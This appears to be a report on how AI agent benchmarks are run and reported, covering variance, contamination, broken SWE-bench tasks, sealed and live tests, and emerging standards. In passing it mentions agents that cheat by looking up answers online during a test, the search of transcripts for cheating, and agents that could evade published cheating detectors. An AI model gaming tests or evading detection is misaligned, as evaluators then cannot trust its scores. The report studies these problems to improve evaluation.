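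However, an evaluator who runs every task only once can't tell an unreliable agent from one with fixed strengths and weaknesses, and can't calculate pass^k. Results can vary a lot between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of configurations, agents finished in only some of five runs. Running all tasks once and repeating a random sample of them is enough to estimate the within-task variance, and takes fewer runs than repeating every task.

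Evaluators can also save money by adding runs only when two agents' scores are close, but they need to set the rule for adding runs and the maximum number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs and testing until one agent's lead becomes significant, they will find false differences more often than the stated 5%.

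## Held-out tasks for models and for agents

Evaluators use held-out tasks to guard against models that have already seen the test and scaffolds that developers have tuned on it. Error bars do not account for either problem.

### What a held-out set prevents

In model testing, a held-out set protects against contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It also protects against overfitting through repeated use. Developers who choose among many versions of a model by their scores on one test tend to choose one that happens to suit those questions.

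Contamination can be accidental. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how GPQA, the set of science questions from which GPQA-Diamond is drawn, got into one model's training data. GPQA has no training questions, but Hugging Face labels its only published part "train" by default. The program that assembled the training data relied on that label and included the whole test. The same kind of mistake affected three other benchmarks. No sudden jump in a score had alerted the developers to the problem. They then recalculated the average for every model they compared, leaving out GPQA.

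Repeated use of test sets has done surprisingly little harm, at least in image recognition. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over, so a ranking can hold even when the scores are too high.

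Answers can still reach a model when a test is kept private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five types of contamination in *Benchmark Contamination*.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | A web crawl picks up the benchmark | Hold the items out |
| Derivative | The source behind the item | Published case reports behind a private medical test | Write items that combine several sources |
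| Temporal | The later outcome | A question about a discovery that scientists have since made | Ask about events after the training data ends |
| Distributional | The general pattern | A new word problem built on a familiar template | Change names and numbers and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the solution online | Isolate the environment and read transcripts |

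Holding tasks out prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination mainly affects agents, because a model without tools can't look up answers. Whether it occurs also depends on the individual run, so benchmark builders can't rule it out in advance.

### Scaffolds fitted to the test

Agent benchmarks seldom have more than a few hundred tasks, and a developer can fit both the model and the scaffold to them. In "AI Agents That Matter" (2024), Kapoor and colleagues consider this overfitting much more serious than contaminated training data. A model that saw a task in training may not remember it, but a developer can write knowledge of the task directly into the scaffold's code. In principle, a scaffold that looked up stored answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

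The main example in "AI Agents That Matter" is STeP, which then led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten points more than the next agent. Its scaffold contained procedures written for WebArena's tasks. For instance, it opened a Reddit user's profile by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. This design was sensible for STeP's developers, who had set out to handle a fixed list of known tasks. But 35.8% would be a very misleading estimate of how well STeP would handle a company's own website.

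Developers can now leave this tuning to a coding agent, which reads transcripts and scores, rewrites the scaffold and tests it again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies scored scaffolds on the same tasks used to tune them. In the paper's experiments, improvements from tuning scaffolds on some Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

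Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tries ten scaffolds on 45 tasks, with one run per task. Each scaffold would solve 60% of these tasks on average, and the within-task variance is 0.10, as in the earlier examples. Chance typically moves each score by √(0.10 / 45), or 4.7 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 times that amount above 60%, or about 67%.

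Results from automatic tuning fit this pattern. In 115 of the 162 runs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was lower than the best score during tuning. A difference between the two sets of tasks could also explain some of these drops.

Agent tasks are even harder to keep unseen when they come from public sources. For example, the fix for each SWE-bench task is in the later code of an open-source project. Model developers could not remove all such code from their training data without losing much of what models learn to program from.

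### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the public ones. They defined four levels of generality and sorted 17 agent benchmarks into them in 2024.

| Level | Purpose of the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under stable conditions, such as school mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
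| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site whose layout changes | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one field, such as using the web | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in many fields | New fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose developers only said they intended to create one. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The team often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be because its paper did not make this clear. For example, WebArena would need websites that change over time if it is meant to test particular web tasks, but tasks that agent developers had never seen if it is meant to test general web use.

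These counts are now more than two years old. More recently, Angulo and colleagues audited what 41 documents disclose about the scores they report. Of these, 21 came from seven organisations and 20 were evaluation papers. No document addressed all five types of contamination, and only 13% stated how much effort went into elicitation. That percentage is rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the audit counts disclosures rather than held-out sets, it can't show whether the 2024 figure has improved.

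Even new tasks may share features with the old ones that are unrelated to the ability being tested. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, a statement of units such as "in millions" comes directly before a table 95.2% of the time. A scaffold tuned to look for units only there would do well on held-out questions too, but could fail on documents with another layout.

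The team therefore kept the tasks the same and changed their format. On 21 held-out tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a tuned scaffold's lead over the original fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points when the team reformatted the problem reports and reordered the tools' output. This is weak evidence, because the drop is equivalent to one task in 21. The effect was clearer on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts. After the team removed the shortcuts, a scaffold tuned by an ordinary method scored 18.27%, while one tuned to withstand format changes scored 38.30%.

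### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the tasks.

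OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report did not request.

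OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for o3, so the rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 it picked is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82 without prior knowledge, the highest score an agent could get honestly would be about 84%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem report did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A more capable model without that memory would probably have failed. Faulty tests and contamination therefore made each other worse, because the tests rewarded details that a model could know only from the published fix or the material around it. This case resembles derivative contamination. A private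 copy of the task would not have prevented it, because Django's release notes would still have been public.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced exact details of some problem reports or fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the report and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

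This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had memorized. GPT-5 also had the correct fix while it asked its questions, although another model checked whether it had revealed too much in the strongest cases. A 2025 comparison by Liang and colleagues, cited in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), supports OpenAI's conclusion. It found that leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark, which general familiarity with programming does not fully explain.

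Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, and found that the last one to report a SWE-bench Verified score appeared in April 2026. They also found that the ten best agents in September 2026 scored within 3.6 points of one another, too close for the benchmark's 500 tasks to distinguish them, which is a reason to drop it even without contamination.

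OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer tasks from both public and private code. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Within eight months, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher had judged 27.4% of the public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers had judged 34.1% to be broken. The replacement thus reduced contamination but still had faulty tests.

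OpenAI asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, instead of choosing an existing one as a replacement. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* takes this approach. Experts wrote its 100 tasks, and 76 of them remain private. Its builders also checked the tasks for overlap with 93 public benchmark datasets.

### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, a custodian keeps the tasks and answers and runs the evaluation. NIST (2026) launched one in July called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data owners submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers submit models. NIST tests the models and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

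AITE does not test agents yet. To do so, NIST would have to run their scaffolds, tools and environments, as well as the model, inside the sealed system. AITE started with results from a single model on three tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST, all three involve image analysis with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting a model's results on so few datasets to carry over to new data and tasks. It plans to expand AITE in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

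Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from inspecting them. OpenAI found the faults in both coding benchmarks by reading problem reports, tests and the models' attempts. If those benchmarks had been secret, only the custodian could have found the faults this way, and readers would have had to trust scores from a test in which perhaps 30% of the tasks were broken.

A custodian can reduce this problem by publishing audit results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to provide an audit trail with these results, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A custodian could supply much of this without releasing any tasks.

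Benchmark builders can also publish some tasks and keep the rest private. Readers can then inspect a sample, and evaluators can check for contamination by seeing whether public scores are suspiciously higher than private ones. But this check needs many tasks in both parts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 24 public and 76 private tasks. With scores around 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±22 points, so the check would reveal only very severe contamination.

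### Renewed tasks

Evaluators can also keep making new tasks instead of guarding old ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses a program to generate fresh electrical engineering problems from a private seed, a starting value that determines what the program produces. Three agents each attempted one public and one fresh problem from each of 41 families, and all three scored at least as high on the fresh ones. Contamination would normally make scores higher on the public problems. The result doesn't rule out contamination, though, because the strongest agents were already close to the maximum score and the fresh problems may have been slightly easier. The fresh problems also come from the same families as the public ones, so a scaffold fitted to those families would still do well.

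*DailyReport* (2026) bases its 150 tasks on recent events and updates them regularly. A model can't have learned about events after its training data ends, but newer models are trained on more recent data, so the tasks have to be replaced continually.

Renewing tasks makes it harder to compare results over time. Dong and colleagues counted an agent result as comparable with one for the same company's previous flagship model if the benchmark, version, subset of tasks and scaffold all matched. They found that only a third of the agent results in a typical model card met this standard. Contamination is responsible for only part of this, because companies change benchmarks for many reasons.

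Evaluators can link two editions of a benchmark by running one agent on both. Suppose agent A scored 50% on the spring tasks and agent B scored 55% on the autumn tasks. A third agent, C, scored 40% in spring and 48% in autumn. If the autumn tasks are eight points easier for every agent, B's 55% is equivalent to 47% in spring, so A is ahead. But the new tasks may suit some agents better than others, and the correction adds the uncertainty of C's two scores to the comparison. The method also requires C's model to remain available.

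Dong and colleagues argue that finer scoring could make some replacements unnecessary. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with numerical scores. When the team counted a contest as passed if a model did at least as well as the median human, the top ten models were statistically tied. The numerical scores from the same runs separated them into three groups.

Finer scoring requires a quantity to measure, such as a program's speed. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 check such a quantity, and none of the 30 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified do. Finer scoring also doesn't prevent a model from reproducing memorized answers.

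### Live environments

A benchmark on the live web can keep its tasks while the correct answers change. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks of this kind, including one to find a bag for under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. Each task has fixed criteria for success but no fixed answer. The grader compares each claim with the current version of the web page the agent cites, so a recommendation can lose points when a shop raises the price.

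To measure this effect, the team graded the same set of old outputs three times. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Random variation in the grader probably doesn't explain the drop, because the scores from five gradings of another fixed set of outputs all fell within one percentage point.

The team also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each set of outputs promptly. The agents' scores did not decline systematically, and their ranking stayed the same. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the comparisons between agents kept the same order.

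Evaluators should therefore grade live tasks soon after the run. If they graded one agent's month-old outputs alongside another agent's fresh ones, the older outputs could lose more than seven points from the delay alone. Scores from different months may still be comparable if evaluators graded each set promptly.

The evidence for stable rankings covers only one month and three of the benchmark's 23 configurations, all of which use Codex. The gaps between these three were also large compared with the changes between runs. Many agents on the leaderboard are much closer together. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed 49.35% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 48.05%, a difference of one task. The experiment provides no evidence that such an order would last.

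Live benchmarks also need regular maintenance. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) avoids tying tasks to particular websites and promises to update or replace any task that a website change makes much easier, harder or impossible. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks for periodic manual checks. It records each change as a new version and archives the old ones.

An archive of tasks and graders helps readers interpret an old score, but evaluators also need saved copies of the web pages to repeat the test under the original conditions. These copies can make a search task much easier, as the UniACE trials suggested.

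## Standards that would make agent results comparable

Dong and colleagues found that only a third of the agent results in a typical model card are comparable with the same company's earlier results. Common standards could raise that share. Government bodies have begun to write some, but their guidance so far covers models much better than agents.

### What official bodies have written

NIST's main text on the subject is the draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, released it on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agent systems as well as language models. It is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI.

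The draft has three parts, which follow the order of an evaluation:

- In the part on objectives, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to learn and to choose benchmarks that suit that purpose.
- The part on running the test covers the protocol, the code, the record of results and the search for bugs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* lists the principles for designing a protocol as comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and cost control.
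- The part on analysis and reporting covers error bars, shared data and claims that go no further than the evidence. NIST suggests publishing results for each task as well as averages, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft treats an agent's scaffold, stopping conditions and budgets for tokens, time and money as settings of the protocol. Recording these settings lets readers see when two results come from different scaffolds, but evaluators still have to decide whether to use one scaffold for every model or the best one for each.

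A final version of AI 800-2 does not seem to exist yet. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its documents now refer to "SI" instead of AI and have new numbers. In early December 2026, NIST's list of AI news went back to February and did not include a final version under the old number or a new one. The centre's newest draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, not what an agent can do alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

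The renamed centre has at least defined an agent, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from NIST, NSA and CISA to handling agents that act without authorisation during training or testing. The guide describes an agent system as typically at least one model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. By that definition, an evaluator who names only the model has not fully identified what was tested.

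The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on a list of practices and open questions, which NIST announced in February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network completed its first full guide in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

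The guide does not cover agent evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and how the isolated environment is configured. For these it refers to the NIST draft, an example protocol from METR, the reliability paper by Rabanser and colleagues, and the paper that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. An evaluator looking for agreed international advice on agents therefore finds an American draft and three documents by researchers. The guide also takes its design principles from the NIST draft, so their agreement is not independent support.

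The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets more general requirements. AI companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter sets three conditions for tests of models: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure and not a fault in the method. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test under the same conditions gets a consistent result.

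A result can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, the empty agent's 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks is reproducible but not internally valid. Even results that meet all three may not be comparable, because two companies could each test a sound set of tasks in a realistic scaffold and publish everything needed to repeat the test, but use different tasks and scaffolds.

### Repeated runs, varied conditions and transcripts

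In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a Princeton University group asks NIST to say more about reliability. The same group developed the twelve reliability measures, so it is recommending its own framework.

The NIST draft lets evaluators adjust the number of runs per task to balance cost against uncertainty. The Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and wants evaluators to vary the instructions, the data and the behaviour of tools, as it did in its own robustness tests. The NIST draft warns that the usual statistics may leave out the effects of prompt wording and the environment. Testing an agent under several conditions would measure those effects.

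The third request is for the release of transcripts. NIST treats this mainly as an aid to reproducibility, but the Princeton University group argues in its comment that nobody can assess an agent's safety without them. When the group checked tau-bench transcripts against a list of rules, the most common violation across all the models was wrong charges and refunds, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

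Meeting all these requests could be expensive. A benchmark with 50 tasks needs 50 runs if the agent attempts each task once. It needs 1,000 if the agent attempts each task five times under the original conditions and five times under each of three kinds of disturbance. An evaluator needs this kind of evidence to claim that an agent is dependable. For a claim about average success, the money is usually better spent on more tasks.

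Evaluators should also check tasks for errors before using them to measure reliability. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. When the Princeton group removed tau-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. A rule that required more measurements without also requiring sound tasks could therefore produce detailed but misleading reliability figures.

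Released transcripts contain the tasks and often the solutions, which could end up in training data. An evaluator can reduce this risk by encrypting the files or giving them only to reviewers, but fewer people could then check the result.

### Four kinds of standard

Proposals for making agent results comparable differ in how much they ask of the evaluator.

| Standard | What it makes comparable | What can still differ |
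|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of settings | Nothing by itself, but readers can see which results match | Every choice the evaluator makes |
| Reproducible package | A result and another evaluator's repeat of it | Results from different packages |
| Shared running software | Task format, starting state and records | Scaffold, model settings and limits |
| Independent reruns | All results from one organisation's test | Results from other organisations |

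Disclosing how an agent was tested is the easiest standard to adopt. If one team gives its agent an hour per task and another allows three, readers who know this can decline to compare the scores, but they cannot work out what the first agent would have scored with three hours. ARC Prize discloses its settings and costs, but most of the agent papers in the twelve-paper audit left out important details. CAISI has also written that many evaluations of AI systems lack a precise statement of what they measured.

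A reproducible package includes the materials as well as the description. At a minimum, it would contain the task list, the environment images with their digests, the scaffold's code and configuration, the grader, the result of each run and the transcripts. Another evaluator could then repeat the test without asking the developer how it worked. The code also includes settings that nobody thought to list. For example, a form written before ARC-AGI-3 might have had no field for whether the model keeps its reasoning between moves, but the scaffold's code would have shown it.

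Such a package works best for an open model in an open scaffold. The developer of a commercial product may update the scaffold or withdraw the model, and a test on the live web can't be repeated exactly even with all the code. Adoption is partial here too. Public submissions to SWE-bench Verified include results for each task, which let Qiu study clustering in them, but a full package would require more.

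Shared software for running evaluations standardises the harness. Inspect, created by the UK AI Security Institute, divides a test into a set of tasks, a solver (a single prompt or an entire scaffold) and a scorer (the grader). METR and Epoch AI also use Inspect. Terminal-Bench's developers made Harbor, which they use to run that benchmark. Harbor stores each task as a folder with instructions, an environment, tests and a reference solution, and it can run several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on the same task.

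This software saves work and makes records easier to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Inspect and Moonshot, another evaluation tool, come with many public benchmarks. But two evaluators who both use Inspect can still choose different scaffolds, effort levels and time limits, so using the same software does not ensure that their scores are comparable. Standardising the scaffold as well, as UniACE does, removes more differences, but scaffolds suit some models better than others. Sharing software also means that a bug in how it counts tokens or resets an environment affects every user until someone finds it.

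In an independent rerun, one organisation tests all the agents itself under the same conditions. ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Vals AI work this way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out general testing parameters, prompt templates and methods of reading answers for its evaluations, which include Terminal-Bench 4.0. The US government also tests models. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and agreed to support evaluation in federal purchasing.

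Independent evaluators lack the developer's incentive to report only its best result, but they can still disagree with each other, as two did about Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. If one of them chose a poor setting, a published package would let the developer point it out and others test whether correcting it changes the score.

These standards work best together. If evaluators publish a package, an independent organisation can rerun a sample of tasks, which costs much less than repeating every test.

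### A specimen result report

The values in the following report are invented. It describes a test of a fictional system, Model M in Scaffold S, on a fictional benchmark of 104 office software tasks.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system solves 62.0% of office software tasks like those in Benchmark B, version 1.2 |
| Model version and effort | Model M, release of 3 November 2026, high effort, through the developer's own interface |
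| Scaffold version | Scaffold S 2.3, with published code and configuration |
| Settings tried | Three, compared on 40 separate tuning tasks |
| Tools | Command line, file editor, and a browser restricted to approved sites |
| Environment image | Published digest, four processors, 16 GB of memory |
| Limits | 60 minutes and $10 per run, with 15 runs reaching a limit |
| Tasks excluded | Four of 104, because their environments did not start |
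| Runs per task | Five, for 500 runs with 310 successes |
| Interval and method | ±7.9 points, from a standard error that treats each task's runs as a cluster |
| Cost | 900 million input tokens and 18 million output tokens, or $1,980 |
| Grader error rate | Two false passes in 100 passing runs and five false failures in 100 failing runs |
| Transcripts | All 500 available to reviewers, with the method used to search them for cheating |

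The claim covers only one system and one kind of task, because the test could not show that Model M has a 62% chance of doing office work in general. If the report is for buyers, the claim should also specify whether a person will check the agent's work, since a success rate that is acceptable with review may not be acceptable without it.

Readers can use the other fields to test the claim. If the four excluded tasks counted as failures, the score would fall to 59.6%, and if the system had solved them all, it would rise to 63.5%. The exclusions therefore matter little here, though they could decide a comparison with a system that scored 61%. The limits also matter little, because only 15 of the 500 runs reached one, so removing the limits could have added at most three points.

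Suppose the variance between tasks is 0.1456 and the variance between runs of the same task is 0.09. The standard error is then:

√(0.1456 / 100 + 0.09 / 500) = 0.040

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the interval of ±7.9 points for similar tasks. For these 100 tasks alone, only the second term applies, and the interval is ±2.6 points. The narrower interval is useful for checking a rerun. If an independent evaluator repeats the whole test under the same conditions, the two scores should differ by less than 3.7 points (2.6 × √2) 95% of the time. A rerun that scored 55% would suggest something had changed, such as the model behind the interface.

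The cost comes to $3.96 per run and $6.39 per success, which readers can recalculate from the token counts if prices change.

Grading errors go in both directions. If 2% of all passes and 5% of all failures are wrong, the corrected score is:

0.62 × 0.98 + 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.627, or 62.7%

The errors nearly cancel out, but the correction is uncertain because it depends on a small sample. Five false failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, so false failures could be lowering the score by one to four points.

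The transcripts should include the model's reasoning as well as its actions and their results, as UK AISI's do. Some companies withhold part of a model's reasoning, in which case evaluators should note this in the report. Hamin and Edelman encourage evaluators who report agent results to explain how they reviewed the transcripts. A statement that reviewers found no cheating means little if they searched only for visits to one website.

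### Which fields have to match

Different comparisons require another report to match the specimen in different fields. The next table marks a field "same" if a difference in it would make the comparison misleading.

| Field | Two models | Two systems | One system over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and effort | Being compared | Part of what is being compared | May change with an update |
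| Scaffold and tools | Same | Part of what is being compared | May change with an update |
| Tasks and exclusions | Same | Same | Same |
| Environment and computing resources | Same | Same | Same |
| Limits | Same, and high enough to matter rarely | Same, or each product's normal limits | Same |
| Grader | Same | Same | Same, or regrade the old runs |
| Results per task | Needed for a narrow interval | Needed for a narrow interval | Needed for a narrow interval |
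| Cost | Helps to match effort | Needed | Needed, with token counts |

Reasoning effort is hard to match between two models, because "high" at one company may allow far more reasoning than "high" at another. The evaluator can run each model at several effort levels and compare either their scores at similar cost or their best scores. A dollar limit also affects models unequally, since $10 buys more steps from a cheaper model. Such a limit is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget, but it makes the models' abilities harder to compare. Testing both models in a second scaffold would also make the ranking more trustworthy.

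When an evaluation compares two agent systems, their scaffolds can differ because the scaffold is part of the product. The evaluator needs to report cost, and to run each task several times if the buyer needs an agent that succeeds every time. The evaluator should keep the tasks, grader and computing resources the same, or one product may win only because it ran on a better machine.

Tracking one system over time requires its old results for each task, not just the average. Suppose version 2.4 of Scaffold S raises the score from 62% to 68% on the same 100 tasks, while the variance between tasks stays the same and the variance between runs falls to 0.072. If only the two averages and their error bars are available, the interval for the six-point gain is ±11.2 points, so the update may have made no difference. If the developer also published the results for each task, and the two versions'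 success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the paired interval is ±4.9 points, and chance would not easily explain the gain.

Publishing a small file with the results for each task can therefore be more useful than many extra runs. NIST suggests that evaluators consider releasing such results. Releasing them should be required of anyone who claims that one agent beats another, unless they have to protect a private test, in which case they can publish the results under anonymous task numbers.

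### Whether standards would freeze a changing practice

Official standards are slow to write, and agents change quickly. In the ten months that the NIST draft has been open or under revision, the ARC Prize Foundation has launched ARC-AGI-3 and a model has reached 100% on it. Formal international standards take longer still. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on AI testing and invited comments until September, as an early step towards a proposal to international standards bodies.

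A standard that prescribed one scaffold, a 20-step limit or a temperature of zero could soon force evaluators to use a poor method. NIST has other projects that leave evaluators more freedom. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that the August draft of AI 200-2 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of one test for everyone. This makes a test more relevant to the organisation that designs it, but two organisations that follow the method may produce results that aren't comparable.

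Supporters of standards can reply that a reporting rule doesn't dictate the method, because evaluators can enter any scaffold and any limits on the reporting form. Numbered versions, as Pengyu Zhu and colleagues propose for their common framework, would let the form change while keeping the changes visible. The list of evaluations at Artificial Analysis already works somewhat like this, showing version numbers for many benchmarks and keeping older ones, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1, in a separate group of legacy tests.

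This reply is convincing for disclosure and packages but weaker for shared scaffolds and independent reruns, where the evaluator has to choose a method and keep to it. An evaluator who improves the method must either rerun old agents or start a new series of results. The evaluator can link the new series to the old one by running several agents under both versions of the method.

### Tuning to the standard

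Any standard that leads to a ranking also gives developers something to optimise. If everyone used mini-SWE-agent, developers could train their models to do well with it, and scores would rise faster than performance in other scaffolds. This training is not cheating, but it makes the common scaffold less representative of ordinary use. Evaluators can detect it by occasionally testing the leading models in an unannounced scaffold. If a model loses its lead there, the lead probably depended on the common scaffold.

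Reporting standards are harder to exploit because they don't produce a score that developers can raise. Developers can still comply while choosing what to report. A team might test ten configurations on the final tasks, select the best and fill in every field accurately for that one. The specimen report therefore includes a field for settings tried, but readers also need to know whether the team tuned on separate tasks. An independent rerun on unseen tasks is a better check than the company's own account, because outsiders can't easily verify how many attempts it made.

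A complete form can also give a false impression of quality. In a commentary on NIST's AI 200-2 draft, Corporate Compliance Insights warns compliance staff that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. The test needs to be designed to show what the organisation needs to know about the system in its intended use. Similarly, a result report that gives the grader's error rate as 40% would satisfy a rule that asks only for disclosure, but the score would be nearly useless.

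This matters more as decisions come to depend on the results. The Box Commons expects evaluations to inform professional certification, legal compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training. Such readers may need a minimum standard, such as a maximum grader error rate or at least one independent rerun, as well as a form. A minimum that works for a customer service agent may not suit a coding agent, so each field would probably need its own.

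Standards may also help evaluators deal with agents that cheat. Hamin and Edelman call for common methods of finding and preventing cheating across benchmarks. Publishing every detail of a detection method could help a developer's agents evade detection, whether or not the developer intends it, especially if the developer trains a model against the same detector. Evaluators can publish what counts as cheating and how accurate their detector is while keeping some test cases private.

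### The burden on small groups

A university team with a few thousand dollars can't test agents on the scale of a large company. The runs in the specimen report cost $1,980, while running each task once would cost about $400. Human review may cost more than the runs. If checking a transcript takes 15 minutes, checking the 200 transcripts used to measure the grader error rate would take 50 hours and cost $3,000 at $60 an hour.

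If journals or leaderboards required all of this for every result, some useful work would never be published. Large companies could comply more easily, although many of the doubtful comparisons come from their announcements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recognises part of the problem. Its guide makes cost control a design principle, and the Network says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

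Most of the specimen's fields, however, cost almost nothing. The evaluator already knows the model, scaffold, tools, limits and number of runs, and software such as Inspect or Harbor can record the tokens and store the transcripts. The expensive fields are the interval, if it requires extra runs, and the grader error rate. A sensible rule would relate these to the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the basic settings |
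|---|---|
| An agent can do this task | One successful run and its transcript |
| An agent solves about 60% of such tasks | A random sample of tasks, an interval and a check of the grader |
| Agent A is better than agent B | Matching conditions, results per task and a check that grading is equally accurate for both |
| An agent is dependable enough to work alone | Repeated runs, varied conditions and a review of harmful failures |

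Under this rule, a small group could publish an interesting result from 20 tasks as long as it did not present a five-point difference as a discovery. Funders and AI companies could also pay to rerun evaluations whose results matter to many people, so a small team would have to publish a package but not pay for the replication.

Standards that call for publishing transcripts and results for each task may also help small evaluators, because without them only a group that can afford its own runs can examine a published score. Hardy and colleagues, for instance, could study the HAL leaderboard's runs because another group had already paid for them and published the results.

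### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers accept less comparable results to test agents under more realistic conditions. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in the real world, and people follow its work and judge the outcome. An evaluator might ask an agent to build a small app and get it accepted by an app store. The agent would have to write the program, create an account, respond to reviewers and deal with rules that may change during the attempt.

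An ordinary benchmark leaves out much of this because its tasks need a starting state that evaluators can restore and usually a result that a program or model can grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score automatically and away from those they want to measure. Better error bars do not solve this, because they describe uncertainty about performance on tasks like the ones in the test.

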